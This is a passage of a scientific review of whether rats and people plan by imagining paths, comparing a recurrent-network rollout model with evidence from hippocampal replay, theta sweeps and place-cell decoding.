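Thinking gives the network no new facts about the maze, so it can help only by changing a choice. Suppose a rat can choose between two arms. Arm A is worth 5.5. Arm B is worth 8 if a short route leads to its food and 2 if the rat must take a long way round, and the rat considers both equally likely. It has seen the walls but has not yet worked out the route.

On average B is worth 5, so a rat that chooses at once should take A and get 5.5. A rat that works out the route first takes B when it is worth 8 and A otherwise:

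$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 8 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 5.5 = 6.75$$

Planning is therefore worthwhile if the rat gives up less than 1.25 in reward to do it. If the rat could otherwise get 0.5 per second, it should be willing to pause for up to 2.5 seconds.

Imagining a route helps the rat less when its imagination is unreliable. If the rat works out the route correctly with probability $q$, the gain is $3q - 1.75$. The gain is 0.8 when $q$ is 0.85 and falls to zero when $q$ is about 0.58, even though the rat is still right more often than not.

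The gain also depends on how close the options are. If A were worth 7, looking first would gain only 0.5, and if A were worth 8 it would gain nothing, because no discovery about B could improve the choice. The gain is largest when A is worth 5, the same as B on average. A planner should therefore be most willing to pause when its options look about equally good, which is also when a slow comparison of cached values takes longest. The two explanations make different predictions if the rat already knows that B is worth exactly 5. A planner would then have no reason to pause before choosing between 5 and 5.5, but a comparison of cached values would still be slow.

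The same calculation applies to the network, where a rollout takes 120 milliseconds and a move takes 400. If a rollout shortens the route by one move in half of all cases and otherwise changes nothing, it saves 200 milliseconds on average and is worth doing. If it helps in only a quarter of cases, it saves 100 milliseconds on average and isn't worth doing.

### Thinking times in people

Jensen and colleagues analysed the play of 94 people, who received a bonus for every return to the goal. They also had people play mazes that displayed the best path, and used response times in these mazes to estimate how long it took to see the maze and press a key without planning a route. People thought longer when the goal was farther away and before their first move from a new square.

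The trained networks used rollouts on about 30 percent of their steps, more often far from the goal and early in each trip. Jensen and colleagues also made the networks follow each person's moves and recorded the probability of a rollout at every new square. This probability correlated with the person's thinking time at $r = 0.186$. Distance to the goal alone correlated more strongly with thinking time, at $r = 0.272$. After they removed the effect of distance, the correlation between rollouts and thinking time fell to 0.070, which corresponds to about half a percent of the variation.

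The distance effect is compatible with planning, since longer routes should take longer to plan, but as in Sokoban, any method that takes longer for longer routes would also produce it. The correlation that remains after accounting for distance is reliably above zero, so the network captures something beyond distance. However, this correlation is too small to show that people sample imagined paths as the network does.

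The timing of rollouts also resembles how VTE in rats changes over time. While looking for the goal, both people and networks thought more in the later stages, when fewer squares could still contain it. As training progressed, the networks used fewer rollouts and reacted more directly. A planner would therefore be expected to show the rise and fall of hesitation seen in Tolman's rats, although comparing cached values can also produce this pattern.

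### Removing the content of a pause

Jensen and colleagues established what the pauses did for the network by altering the rollouts directly. They forced the network to make a fixed number of rollouts just after it first found the goal, then let it return to the goal without any more. The return took fewer moves with each additional rollout, up to at least 15. When they set the feedback from the rollouts to zero but kept the extra updates, the improvement was much smaller, so most of the benefit came from the content of the rollouts rather than the extra computing time. Forced thinking steps in the DRC agent can't separate these two effects, because that agent has no distinct imagined result that an experimenter could withhold.

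Fifteen rollouts take 1.8 seconds, as long as four or five moves, so a network that always made that many would often lose time. The timing of rollouts also mattered. The network earned fewer rewards when Jensen and colleagues prohibited rollouts, and also when they kept the number of rollouts the same but shuffled their timing.

The most direct test kept the maze, the network's square and its hidden state fixed. Rollouts were then sampled until one reached the goal and one did not. The successful rollout raised the probability of its own first move, and the unsuccessful one lowered it. Since everything else was identical, the imagined outcome must have caused the difference.

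### Rollouts and replay

Jensen and colleagues identify the recurrent network with the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in controlling behaviour, and the internal model with the hippocampus. On this view, a rollout corresponds to a replay that runs forward from the animal's position. They looked for similarities in recordings that Widloski and Foster published in 2022. The recordings came from three rats in an arena with nine reward wells and six movable walls. The rats alternated between a home well, which stayed the same for a whole session, and an away well, which changed every time. Widloski and Foster had found that when the walls were rearranged, replays quickly began to follow new routes around them to the goal.

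In 37 sessions, replays before trips home crossed walls less often than expected by chance and passed through the home well more often. When a replay reached home without crossing a wall, the rat's next move matched the replay's first step 62 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for replays that led elsewhere. There was no significant difference before trips to an away well, whose location the rat did not know.

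This difference is weaker evidence than it seems. When a rat is about to go home, many of the possible paths home start with the step it will take next, so even randomly drawn paths would tend to match its next move if they ended at home. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the rat may already have favoured the right direction before the replay.

To get around this, Jensen and colleagues examined trials with at least three replays before the rat moved. If each replay improves the policy, later ones should reach the goal more often. Compared with other locations, home was indeed more over-represented in the third replay than in the first ($P = 0.009$), and the second replay showed a similar but less certain increase ($P = 0.068$). They note that rats may simply stop replaying after a success, although an enforced wait of 5 to 15 seconds makes this less likely.

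Mallory, Widloski and Foster (2025) offer another explanation in *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay*, which found that replays just after a rat stops avoid its previous path. In the home-away task, a rat at an away well has just come from home. Its early replays should therefore avoid the way back, and replays of home should become more common later, even if no plan is improving. Jensen and colleagues corrected for time since arrival with a linear trend, but this may not remove a brief effect.

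The length of the rats' pauses was uninformative because it did not increase with the distance home. The rats had to wait anyway, so thinking had almost no downside and they had no reason to stop early.

### Does replay guide the next choice?

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, provide some of the best evidence that replay in rats reflects planning. They recorded from as many as 250 place cells at once while rats searched a two-metre arena with 36 wells. A different well served as home each day, and the first 19 trips home each day started from different wells. Before these trips, replays lasting about a tenth of a second traced paths that often ended at home. The replays matched the path the rat took next better than the path it had just taken, even though the rat had not yet gone home from that well that day.

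The tendency to avoid the previous path may explain part of this result, because it would reduce the replays' match with the past. But it cannot explain why the replays clustered around the direction the rat took next. The replays also matched the rat's next path when it went somewhere other than home, and home then appeared less in them.

Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, reached the opposite conclusion with a task designed to distinguish replay of past experience from planning. Four rats chose among eight arms, and only one arm gave a large reward. After 4 to 15 rewards, the reward moved to another arm without warning, and the rat had to search for it. Before every choice, the rat waited at a central port for 2 to 20 seconds, ample time to replay the arms.

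If these replays had been spread evenly across the arms, each arm would have accounted for 12.5 percent of them. While the rats were searching, the previous goal accounted for about 20 percent, although it no longer gave a reward. The arm they had just visited appeared less often than chance. The arm they were about to choose appeared slightly more often than chance in some rats but not in others, and many trials contained no replay of it. The pattern was much the same once the rats had found the new goal and were returning to it reliably.

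Mistakes give a more direct test of whether the replays influenced the choice. Rats that knew the goal replayed it no less before going to the wrong arm than before going to the right one. Before errors, two rats replayed the arm they were about to visit more than they did before correct choices. A statistical model based on the number of replays of each kind predicted errors no better than chance, or barely better. Replaying the previous goal also did not make a rat more or less likely to go there.

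Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay helps preserve memories of rewarded places and of places the rat has not visited for a while. They also found that replay of the current goal became consistently more frequent only after about five rewards there. This could explain why Pfeiffer and Foster saw so many replays that ended at the home well, which delivered reward repeatedly, but not why replays matched the rats' paths to other places.

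The two tasks may also require different kinds of planning. A rat that remembers the correct arm of an eight-arm maze only has to go there, whereas one in the open arena must find a direction from a new starting point. Replay could help a rat work out a route even if it plays no part in choosing between familiar arms. That would fit the findings of Pfeiffer and Foster but give less support to the model of Jensen and colleagues. If replays were samples from the rat's current policy, they should favour arms the rat is inclined to visit. Yet the rats stopped preferring an old goal within a few trials, while replay of that goal remained elevated for at least two further changes of goal.

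How researchers detect replay could also affect the answer. Gillespie and colleagues looked for it during sharp-wave ripples, but Widloski and Foster (2025) found in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* that some replays occur without ripples, and that ripples mark a subset linked to learning or novelty. Looking only during ripples might therefore pick up too many replays concerned with memory. This probably doesn't explain the result, because Gillespie and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they detected events from overall neuronal firing.

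Replay could also serve different purposes at different moments. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (Wimmer, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful. After they learned the outcome, replay favoured paths they had visited less recently. But timing alone can't reconcile the rat studies, since Gillespie and colleagues found this memory pattern before the choice.

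More recent work has not settled the question. *Long‐Term Memory Updating Parallels Altered Awake and Sleep Hippocampal Replays* (2025) reports that replays occurring while rats consume a reward predict the rats' later choices. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (2025) proposes that replay builds a map that can later direct the animal home from anywhere in the arena. A replay that ends at home would then be useful for many future trips, whether or not it affects the next one. The review *The hippocampus as a generative model* also questions whether replay is a sign of immediate planning, and suggests that it trains the brain's model of the world for later use.

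Replay seems to be a poor candidate for explaining VTE because it rarely happens at the fork. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, the great majority of replays occurred at the main reward site between trials, and only two of the four rats had any near the choice point. One of them twice replayed a path up an arm where it could get a shock and then chose the safe arm. The replay may have steered it away from the shock, or it may have made no difference. When a rat turns its head at a fork, the activity representing the paths ahead is more likely to consist of theta sequences.

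### Choosing what to think about

Jensen's network can decide how much to imagine, but its policy determines what it imagines. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (2026), Chen, Callaway and colleagues let a similar network also choose what to think about. Each "mental action" requests one piece of information, such as the reward at a future state, from a separate module and carries a penalty.

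In one of their tasks, people looked over a branching diagram of 11 states before choosing a path through it, and could see the reward at a state only while looking at it. Both people and networks tended to examine states near the start and to follow up paths that had been rewarding so far. People also went back from a state to the one before it more often than chance, while the network did not. Finding a good reward made the network more likely to choose the state leading there, but finding a bad one did not make it less likely to do so, so its learned method was more optimistic than a full calculation. The researchers had built in the forward order of the network's planning by letting it request a state only after the one leading to it.

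Chen and colleagues also compared the network with human recordings from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The participants had learned a ring of nine objects. Each trial gave them a starting object, a feature that earned points and a feature that ended the sequence. Every object on the way added two points if it had the first feature and subtracted one if it did not, and the participants accepted or rejected the total. A sequence with two rewarded objects and one unrewarded object was worth three points, so they should accept it.

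Among participants whose choices suggested planning, brain activity on trials that began at one object resembled activity on trials that began one object earlier, but with a constant time lag. This would be expected if the participants went through the objects in order. The network's activity showed the same shift, by exactly one step, and the network requested the next object in the ring 97 percent of the time.

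The match is weak evidence about how the brain plans, because the network's design made it very likely. At every step, the network receives the identity of the object it has just requested. If it goes around the ring in order, starting one object earlier will delay the same inputs by one step, and its activity will tend to shift with them. Early in training, Chen and colleagues also made the penalty for requesting an object off the path up to five times the normal penalty for a request. They withheld the rules for earning points and stopping, so the network could not memorize the answers and had to make requests.

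The network also resembles the macaque brain in a way that nobody built in, which is more informative than a similarity that was designed. Chen and colleagues reanalysed recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region that represents the value of options, while macaques looked at two pictures in turn before choosing one. When a macaque looked at the second picture, the activity pattern encoding the first picture's value changed, and roughly the original pattern now encoded the second picture's value. The network developed the same change, called a rotation, without being trained to match the recordings. This suggests that the network and the cortex keep track of values in a similar way as information arrives. It is not evidence of planning, though, because the macaques had already learned the pictures' values and could choose between them without predicting a sequence of states.

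### What a resemblance can establish

Jensen's network shows that short imagined paths can improve choices quickly enough to be worth the time, without any change in the weights, which had been an open question about replay. Judging whether the brain uses this mechanism also requires knowing how well other models explain the same data. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (Diekmann, Cheng and Piray, 2023) describes a model that selects experiences for replay by their strength, their similarity and whether it has recently replayed them. Such replay should also tend to avoid passing through walls, although its purpose is learning and it need not influence the next move. The finding that replay in rats avoids walls is therefore only weak evidence for rollouts over this kind of replay.

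Jensen and colleagues make a more distinctive prediction about the prefrontal cortex. Activity there should change to make the replayed move more likely after a replay with a better outcome than expected, and less likely after one with a worse outcome. If replay only preserved memories, there would be no reason to expect both changes just before a choice. Simultaneous recordings from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex could detect these changes but would leave some doubt about their cause. Jensen and colleagues compared a successful and an unsuccessful rollout from the same hidden state in the network, but in a rat the two kinds of replay will usually begin from different brain states, and that difference may already have determined which way the rat will go.

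## Reading possible paths from the rat hippocampus

An experimenter can read every imagined move directly in the network of Jensen and colleagues. In a rat, researchers can detect an imagined path only from spikes, the brief electrical pulses of neurons, in the few dozen place cells that the electrodes happen to reach. They have to infer a position from these spikes before they can claim that a rat at a fork represented the left arm, and random firing can easily make it look as if the rat did.

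### From spikes to a position

The experimenter first measures how often each place cell fires at each position as the rat runs through the maze. Let $f_i(x)$ be the average rate of cell $i$ at position $x$. Decoding works backward from these rates. Given the spike counts $n$ in a short window of time, Bayes' rule yields the probability of each position:

$$P(x \mid n) = \frac{P(n \mid x)\,P(x)}{P(n)}$$

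Tang, Shin and Jadhav (2021), in *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, make the usual assumptions. All positions are equally likely beforehand, and the cells fire independently of one another. Each cell's spikes follow a Poisson process, which means that they come at random moments around the cell's average rate. For a window of $\tau$ seconds in which cell $i$ fires $n_i$ spikes, the rule becomes

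$$P(x \mid n) = C \left(\prod_i f_i(x)^{n_i}\right) e^{-\tau \sum_i f_i(x)}$$

where $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The product favours positions where the cells that fired usually fire. The exponential counts against positions where the cells together usually fire a great deal, since a quiet window would be surprising there.

Suppose that one cell fires at 20 Hz (20 spikes per second) on the left arm and 1 Hz on the right, and that a second cell does the reverse. The two rates add up to 21 Hz on either arm, so the exponential cancels out. If the first cell fires one spike and the second none, the probability of the left arm is

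$$\frac{20}{20 + 1} \approx 0.95$$

A second spike from the same cell raises it to 99.8 percent.

But the figure of 95 percent assumes that the rat is representing one arm or the other. Suppose it is standing on the stem and representing only the stem, where both cells fire stray spikes at 1 Hz. Whenever the first cell fires, the formula still gives 95 percent for the left arm. Adding the stem as a third possibility lowers this only to 89 percent with a window of 20 milliseconds. Together the two cells fire about two stray spikes per second, so a rat that paused for two seconds would seem to represent an arm about four times while representing only the stem.

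### Telling a path from noise

Such accidents are rarer with more cells. If ten cells behave like the first, three or more of their stray spikes fall within the same 20-millisecond window only about once in 870 windows. That still happens about every 17 seconds, so researchers also look at the order of firing. Five cells that fire once each can do so in 120 orders, and only one of these matches a path outward along the arm. Tang and colleagues analysed a theta cycle only if at least five cells in the region fired during it, and they got similar results with a minimum of ten.

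Researchers scramble the data and count how often a pattern still appears to find out how often it arises by chance. This check is especially important for claims about alternation. If a rat represented the left or the right arm at random on each of four theta cycles, the arms would strictly alternate one time in eight, so a few examples of alternation prove very little.

The researcher should also calculate the firing rates from different laps than the ones being decoded, which is called cross-validation. A cell might fire only one spike in a whole session, while the rat happens to be on the left arm. If that spike were included in the cell's map, decoding it would give the left arm with complete certainty. Decoding laps that were left out of the maps avoids this circularity and shows how often the decoded position matches the rat's actual position.

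This last check fails for look-ahead, because the decoded position is supposed to differ from the rat's own. *On the use of cognitive maps* (Johnson, 2008) proposes instead to test whether the cells are consistent with each other. If the rat represents the end of the left arm, the cells that usually fire there should fire together while the others stay quiet. A mixture of spikes that fits no position is more likely to be noise. *Looking for cognition in the structure within the noise* (Johnson, Fenton and colleagues, 2009) argues more generally for searching apparent noise in this way.

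Some decoders build in an assumption about how fast the represented position can move. Johnson compared versions that assumed 1, 15 and 40 times the rat's running speed with one that let the position jump almost anywhere. Different versions fitted best at different moments. Theta sequences run at about 15 times the rat's speed and replay at about 40, so the comparison helps distinguish them. But a decoder built to favor smooth movement may turn scattered spikes into a path. Tang and colleagues avoided this risk by decoding each window separately.

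### Sweeps at the choice point

Johnson and Redish revived interest in VTE with a finding they reported in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal* (2007). They recorded 237 cells in CA3, a subregion of the hippocampus, from three rats in four sessions. Two sessions used a maze with four T-shaped junctions in a row. Only one side of this maze had food each day, and a rat that took a wrong turn at the last junction had to detour more than three metres. The other two sessions used a maze with a single junction, where a low or high tone on the stem signalled which side had food.

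The decoded position followed the rat closely until the rat paused at the final junction. It then swept ahead of the rat, first down one arm and then down the other. At any moment the probability was concentrated on a single arm, so these sweeps were not a general spread in all forward directions. The local brain rhythm was theta, without the sharp-wave ripples that accompany replay. Sweeps also occurred after mistakes, when an expected sound did not come and the rat was about to turn back.

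The sweeps tended to happen where the rats varied their direction of movement, as they do during VTE. The decoded arm was usually on the side the rat was moving toward but sometimes on the opposite side, so the sweeps cannot be just a response to whatever the rat is facing.

The sweeps also changed with practice, as one would expect of deliberation. In the maze with four junctions, where the rewarded side stayed the same all day, the sweeps first covered both arms, then mostly the rewarded one, and finally became rare, and the rats' pauses shortened. In the maze with the tone, where the correct side changed from lap to lap, the pauses did not shorten and the sweeps continued down both arms.

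These results come from only two sessions on each maze. Johnson reports $p$-values below $10^{-10}$ for the forward direction of the sweeps, but they do not make up for the small number of sessions, because the test counts many short windows from the same few rats. The sweeps were also surprisingly infrequent. They lasted about 0.15 seconds and took up about 9 percent of the time at the choice point, which comes to 0.7 sweeps per lap. If each sweep covers one arm, comparing both would take at least two. Either the rats compared the arms on a minority of laps, or the recordings, with 33 to 72 cells per session, missed many of the sweeps.

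Many sweeps faded before they reached the food. Johnson argues that they could still be useful, because a place along the way may have acquired value through learning. The rat would then look a short distance ahead and rely on that place's cached value for the rest of the path. Game programs do something similar when they stop searching after a few moves and estimate how good the position is. A rat that chose this way would still be planning, but only over the stretch it represented.

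Johnson and Redish showed when the rats represented the two arms, but they did not show that the content of the sweeps determined, or even predicted, which arm a rat then entered.

### Left and right on alternate cycles

Place cells represent the path ahead even when a rat has no choice to make. Drieu and Zugaro (2019), in *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration*, describe the firing pattern that produces this, called phase precession. When the rat enters the stretch of track where a place cell fires, the cell fires late in the theta cycle, then earlier in each successive cycle until the rat leaves. Suppose the stretches of cells A, B and C overlap and lie in that order along the track. Where all three overlap, the rat is leaving A's stretch and has just entered C's, so the cells fire in the order A, B, C within one cycle. During that cycle, the decoded position moves from just behind the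 rat to just in front of it.

On this account, as a rat runs, its place cells regularly fire in sequences that represent a short stretch of the path ahead. These sequences may matter more for memory than for choice. Drieu and Zugaro review evidence that they help to form memories, because cells that fire seconds apart on the track fire milliseconds apart within a cycle, close enough to strengthen the connections between them.

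At a fork, however, there are two paths ahead. In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus* (2019, published in *Cell* in 2020), Kay, Chung and colleagues recorded from rats that ran toward a fork at about 50 centimetres per second and had to remember which arm to take. Some cells that fired when the rat was on the left arm and some that fired when it was on the right were active on alternate theta cycles as it approached the fork. The decoded position also alternated between the left and right arms from one cycle to the next, for four cycles or more.

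When Kay and colleagues shuffled the order of the decoded cycles 10,000 times, only 0.34 percent of the shuffles produced this much alternation. Of the 141 periods of alternation, 93 were individually unlikely to have occurred by chance. Shuffling changes the order of the left and right cycles but not their number, so the result is good evidence for regular switching. However, the test could not show whether the decoder identified the arms too often. The pairs of cells provide a separate check because their alternation can be seen without decoding a position.

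The switching did not depend on a pause, and commonly occurred at high speed and without head scanning. A rat running at 50 centimetres per second covers about 6 centimetres in one theta cycle, so it has time for eight cycles in the last half metre before a fork, or four for each arm. This fits Miles's point that a rat may deliberate without VTE. A pause might give the rat time for something slower than representing the arms, such as weighing them.

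Alternation was strongest as the rats approached the choice point, but the decoded arms did not reliably predict which one a rat would take. This is compatible with planning, because a rat that considered both options evenly would represent them about equally until it decided, and a record of the options alone would not reveal its choice. The same pattern would appear if the hippocampus switched between the available paths automatically and the rat chose in some other way. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing what the rest of the brain does with each option.

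Another result makes the automatic explanation somewhat more plausible. Cells that prefer opposite running directions also took turns firing, representing the rat's actual direction in the first half of a cycle and often the reverse direction in the second. Nautilus' *In brain waves scientists see neurons juggle possible futures* quotes Kay as saying that this is evidence against the hippocampus simply predicting what comes next, since the rat had no apparent reason to consider turning round. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, a later review by researchers who worked on the study, suggests that the hippocampus generates alternatives to the present situation, whether or not they are in the future.

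### Sequences that predict where the rat will go

Sweeps at the choice point and alternation between cycles show that the hippocampus represents places the rat could go. Other studies connect what the rat represents to where it then goes.

Wikenheiser and Redish (2015), in *Hippocampal theta sequences reflect current goals*, measured how far theta sequences reached ahead of rats that were foraging among several feeding sites. The sequences extended farther at the start of a journey to a distant site than to a near one, and their length predicted where the rat would stop. On arrival, they were about equally long regardless of where the rat had started. Phase precession alone, if it always worked the same way, would not explain why sequences lengthen with distance to the goal.

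This link to later behaviour is real, but it does not require the rat to compare options. A rat that had already decided to pass the nearest feeder, perhaps out of habit, could represent a longer stretch of its route simply because it was going farther. The length of the sequence would then reflect the rat's intention but would not show how the rat had formed it.

*Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats* (Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues, 2022) reports that in the last five seconds before a rat entered an arena, the firing of its place cells and other spatial cells predicted its destination and route. Only one of several places was correct each day, so the rats may have been remembering that day's location without working out how to reach it.

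Wang and colleagues provide the evidence most relevant to pausing. Theta sequences occurred while their rats moved, as expected, but theta oscillations and sequences also came in bouts while the animals stood still. The sequences during stillness occurred at a different phase of theta from those during movement, and preferentially represented distant places, above all the arm that the rat would choose next in a working-memory task. Sharp-wave ripples also represented future locations, but they were rare and favoured places that the rats visited often.

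It is less clear whether the theta sequences help the rat decide. A planner should represent both arms while undecided and only later concentrate on one. If the sequences favour the arm the rat will choose from the start of the pause, the rat probably decided earlier and is keeping its decision in mind. If they represent both arms equally at first and then shift toward one, they could reflect the decision as it forms, though the shift might still result from a choice made elsewhere in the brain.

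### Two regions, two kinds of sequence

Tang and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex at the same time, so they could compare a region that represents options with one more directly involved in controlling behaviour. Nine rats learned a W-shaped maze in eight sessions on a single day. From the central arm, a rat had to visit whichever side arm it had not visited last, and by the end the rats chose correctly on about 81 percent of these runs. In each session, the team recorded about 44 place cells in CA1, another hippocampal subregion, and 30 prefrontal cells.

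Theta sequences occurred in both regions. While a rat was still on the central stem, its hippocampal sequences followed the routes to the left and right arms about equally often and did not predict its turn. Its prefrontal sequences more often followed the route it was about to take and predicted the turn well above chance. Once the rat had passed the choice point, both regions mostly represented the arm it had entered.

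About a tenth of the significant sequences occurred in both the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex during the same theta cycle. In these cases, when the hippocampus represented the route that the rat would take, the prefrontal cortex tended to represent the same route. When the hippocampus represented the other route, the prefrontal cortex showed no matching preference. We would expect this pattern if the hippocampus generated the options and the prefrontal cortex followed up only the one it selected, but also if the prefrontal cortex already represented the choice and the hippocampus happened to represent the same route on some cycles.

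Tang and colleagues could also predict the turn from slower hippocampal activity on the stem, decoded in windows of 120 milliseconds. These predictions were more accurate than those from the prefrontal cortex. Many hippocampal cells fire more on the stem before a left turn than before a right turn, or the reverse. So the same cells carry information about the chosen route over longer periods while their theta sequences represent both routes.

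These stem cells also make the prefrontal sequences harder to interpret. The decoder had to assign each sequence to one of two complete routes, which share the stem. It could therefore assign a sequence to the left route even if the sequence ended before the fork, as long as the cells fired as they usually do before a left turn. Such a sequence would predict the choice without representing any place beyond the fork. The rat might only be holding the instruction "go left next", which it could derive from its last visit by simply alternating.

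### What the errors imply

On runs that ended in the wrong arm, the sequences looked much the same as on correct runs. Hippocampal sequences still covered both routes before the choice point, and prefrontal sequences still predicted the arm that the rat entered. The prefrontal sequences therefore reflect the rat's upcoming choice, whether or not it is correct.

Tang and colleagues suspect that the rats made their mistakes before leaving the central feeder. While the rats were still there, joint replay in the two regions did differ between correct and incorrect runs. If a rat had already chosen an arm at the feeder, the alternation on the stem came too late to influence that choice, unless the rat was keeping the other arm as an option in case it changed its mind.

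However, a planning rat could also make mistakes when its theta sequences are normal. It has to represent both arms and then judge which one holds food, and in this maze that judgement depends entirely on remembering the last visit. A rat that represented both arms but misremembered its last visit would choose the wrong one. The similarity between correct and incorrect runs therefore does not rule out planning, but it makes it unlikely that the rats erred because they failed to represent the correct arm. This is a reason to examine how they evaluate the arms they represent.

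### Signs of evaluation

The hippocampal recordings show which places are represented, but not whether the rat has a reason to go to them. Johnson wrote that the critical test of the sweeps would be to examine the regions that receive signals from the hippocampus. One of these is the ventral striatum, deep in the forebrain, where many neurons respond to reward.

In *Covert expectation-of-reward in rat ventral striatum at decision points*, van der Meer and Redish (2009) recorded from the ventral striatum while rats ran a maze task in which hippocampal sweeps were known to occur. Neurons that fired when the rat received food also fired at the final choice point, where there was no food but a wrong turn set the rat back, and again before the rat turned back from a mistake. This firing disappeared as the rats' behaviour became automatic.

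A cached value could explain part of this result, because a junction that regularly leads to food should come to predict food. But such a value should persist or grow with practice, whereas the firing at the junction vanished. Sweeps and VTE also declined with practice, which suggests that all three are part of the same process.

The match is between averages, though. To evaluate two arms, the rat needs a separate estimate for each. In the maze with the moved food, the reward neurons should fire little after a sweep toward A, which is now empty, and much more after a sweep toward D, before the rat turns. If firing only rises during a pause, it could equally reflect excitement about food in general. To test whether the reward signal depends on the path the rat has just represented, researchers would need to record from both regions at once and align the recordings to individual sweeps.

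The orbitofrontal cortex seems to become involved later. In *A functional difference in information processing between orbitofrontal cortex and ventral striatum during decision-making behaviour*, Stott and Redish (2014) recorded from both regions in the spatial delay-discounting task. The ventral striatum carried information about the reward before the rat decided, while the orbitofrontal cortex did so only after the rat had committed to a side. In the macaques whose recordings Chen and colleagues reanalysed, by contrast, orbitofrontal activity tracked the values of two pictures before the animal chose. The rats' orbitofrontal signal came too late to guide the choice, and Stott and Redish suggest that it serves to compare the expected outcome with the one that follows.

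## Theta sweeps that occur without a choice

When a rat runs through an open arena, its theta sequences alternate between left and right, even though it has no arms to choose between. The same alternation occurs when a rat runs toward a fork, where it looks as if the rat is considering each arm in turn. That interpretation assumes that the alternation is related to the fork.

### Left and right in an open arena

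In *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space*, Vollan, Gardner and colleagues (2025) recorded from 16 rats as they searched for crumbs in a square arena 1.5 metres wide. The electrodes reached the medial entorhinal cortex and the neighbouring parasubiculum. The medial entorhinal cortex is a major source of input to the hippocampus and contains grid cells. Unlike a place cell, a grid cell fires at many points, which form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor.

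The team recorded hundreds of cells at once, enough to decode a position every 10 milliseconds. Within a theta cycle, the decoded position usually started at the rat and moved outward in a straight line for about 22 centimetres, at an angle of about 24 degrees to the head. On the next cycle, it moved outward on the other side. Sweeps alternated in 80 percent of sets of three, compared with 61 percent when the researchers shuffled their order. They detected a sweep in about half of all theta cycles, and in 73 percent when they recorded more than 1,000 cells, so they probably missed many sweeps in the smaller recordings.

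Place cells showed the same pattern. In six rats with electrodes in both areas, hippocampal sweeps came about 19 milliseconds after entorhinal ones and pointed to the same side on 70 percent of cycles, compared with 50 percent by chance. The hippocampus may therefore inherit its sweeps from grid cells, although the delay alone doesn't prove it. Some of the mismatches are probably decoding errors, but others could be sweeps that arise in the hippocampus itself.

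Whether a sweep goes left or right seems to depend on cells in the parasubiculum. Ordinary head-direction cells fire when the head points a certain way. Vollan and colleagues found a separate group whose combined activity pointed to the left of the head on one theta cycle and to the right on the next. They inferred a likely circuit from pairs of cells in which one regularly fired just before the other. In this circuit, the direction cells excite grid cells that also respond to direction, and these excite ordinary grid cells whose firing locations lie slightly further in that direction. When the direction signal points left, activity should therefore pass to grid cells whose firing locations are further and further left.

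### Where the rat has never been

The rats had walked over most of the arena, so these sweeps could still have represented possible routes. To rule this out, Vollan and colleagues put some rats on elevated tracks, one of them 10 centimetres wide. A sweep of average length and angle ends about 9 centimetres to the rat's side, beyond the edge of that track.

An ordinary decoder would miss sweeps into places the rat has never visited because it has no firing rates for them. But the firing fields of grid cells keep their positions relative to one another from one environment to the next, so the researchers could use maps from the open arena to decode positions in the empty space beside the track. The sweeps extended into that space, alternating between the two sides of the track. In the open arena, both entorhinal and hippocampal sweeps also passed through the walls.

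The alternation continued in darkness, in new surroundings and during REM sleep, when the theta rhythm persists. It disappeared in slow-wave sleep, which lacks that rhythm. May-Britt Moser, one of the researchers, concludes in *For Twenty Years, Grid Cells Kept a Secret* (Norwegian SciTech News) that "the signal is not primarily about where the rat plans to go".

Vollan and colleagues propose that the sweeps cover the space around the rat efficiently. They simulated an agent that moves along a path and always chooses the sweep that overlaps least with the area it has already covered. If $S_\theta(x)$ is the coverage that a sweep in direction $\theta$ gives to place $x$, and $C_t(x)$ is the total so far, the rule is

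$$\theta_t = \arg\min_\theta \sum_x S_\theta(x)\,C_{t-1}(x), \qquad C_t = C_{t-1} + S_{\theta_t}$$

After a sweep to the left, the agent finds more uncovered ground on the right. It moves forward as it sweeps right, leaving the earlier left sweep further behind, so the left then has more uncovered ground again. On a straight path, the agent settled into sweeps 33 degrees to either side, although the rule doesn't mention left or right.

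The agent predicted individual sweeps less well. When the researchers gave it a rat's actual path and previous sweeps, its predictions correlated with the rat's next direction signal at $r = 0.36$ and alternated in step with it on 69 percent of cycles, compared with 50 percent by chance. A simpler rule that always switched sides might do about as well. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* produces the alternation from adaptation, the tendency of cells that have just been active to respond less for a while, so that activity on the next cycle tends to go to the other side. Neither model includes a choice, and the two are compatible, because adaptation could be how the brain carries out the coverage rule.

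### How scanning could look like deliberation

Suppose a rat is running up the stem of a T-shaped maze and is 25 centimetres from the crossbar. An average hippocampal sweep to the left, 27 centimetres long and 21 degrees from the head, ends about 25 centimetres ahead and 10 centimetres to the side. That point is on the left arm, but the sweep reaches it through the empty corner between the stem and the arm. A decoder restricted to positions on the track has to assign this activity to the track, so the sweep seems to run up the stem and turn left. On the next cycle, a sweep seems to turn right. This would look much like the alternation that Kay and colleagues recorded.

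Nakano, Barry and Clopath (2026) confirmed this in a simulation in *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences*. Their simulated place cells responded to sweeps that did not depend on the shape of the maze, yet decoding the cells' activity with a standard decoder produced sequences that alternated between the arms.

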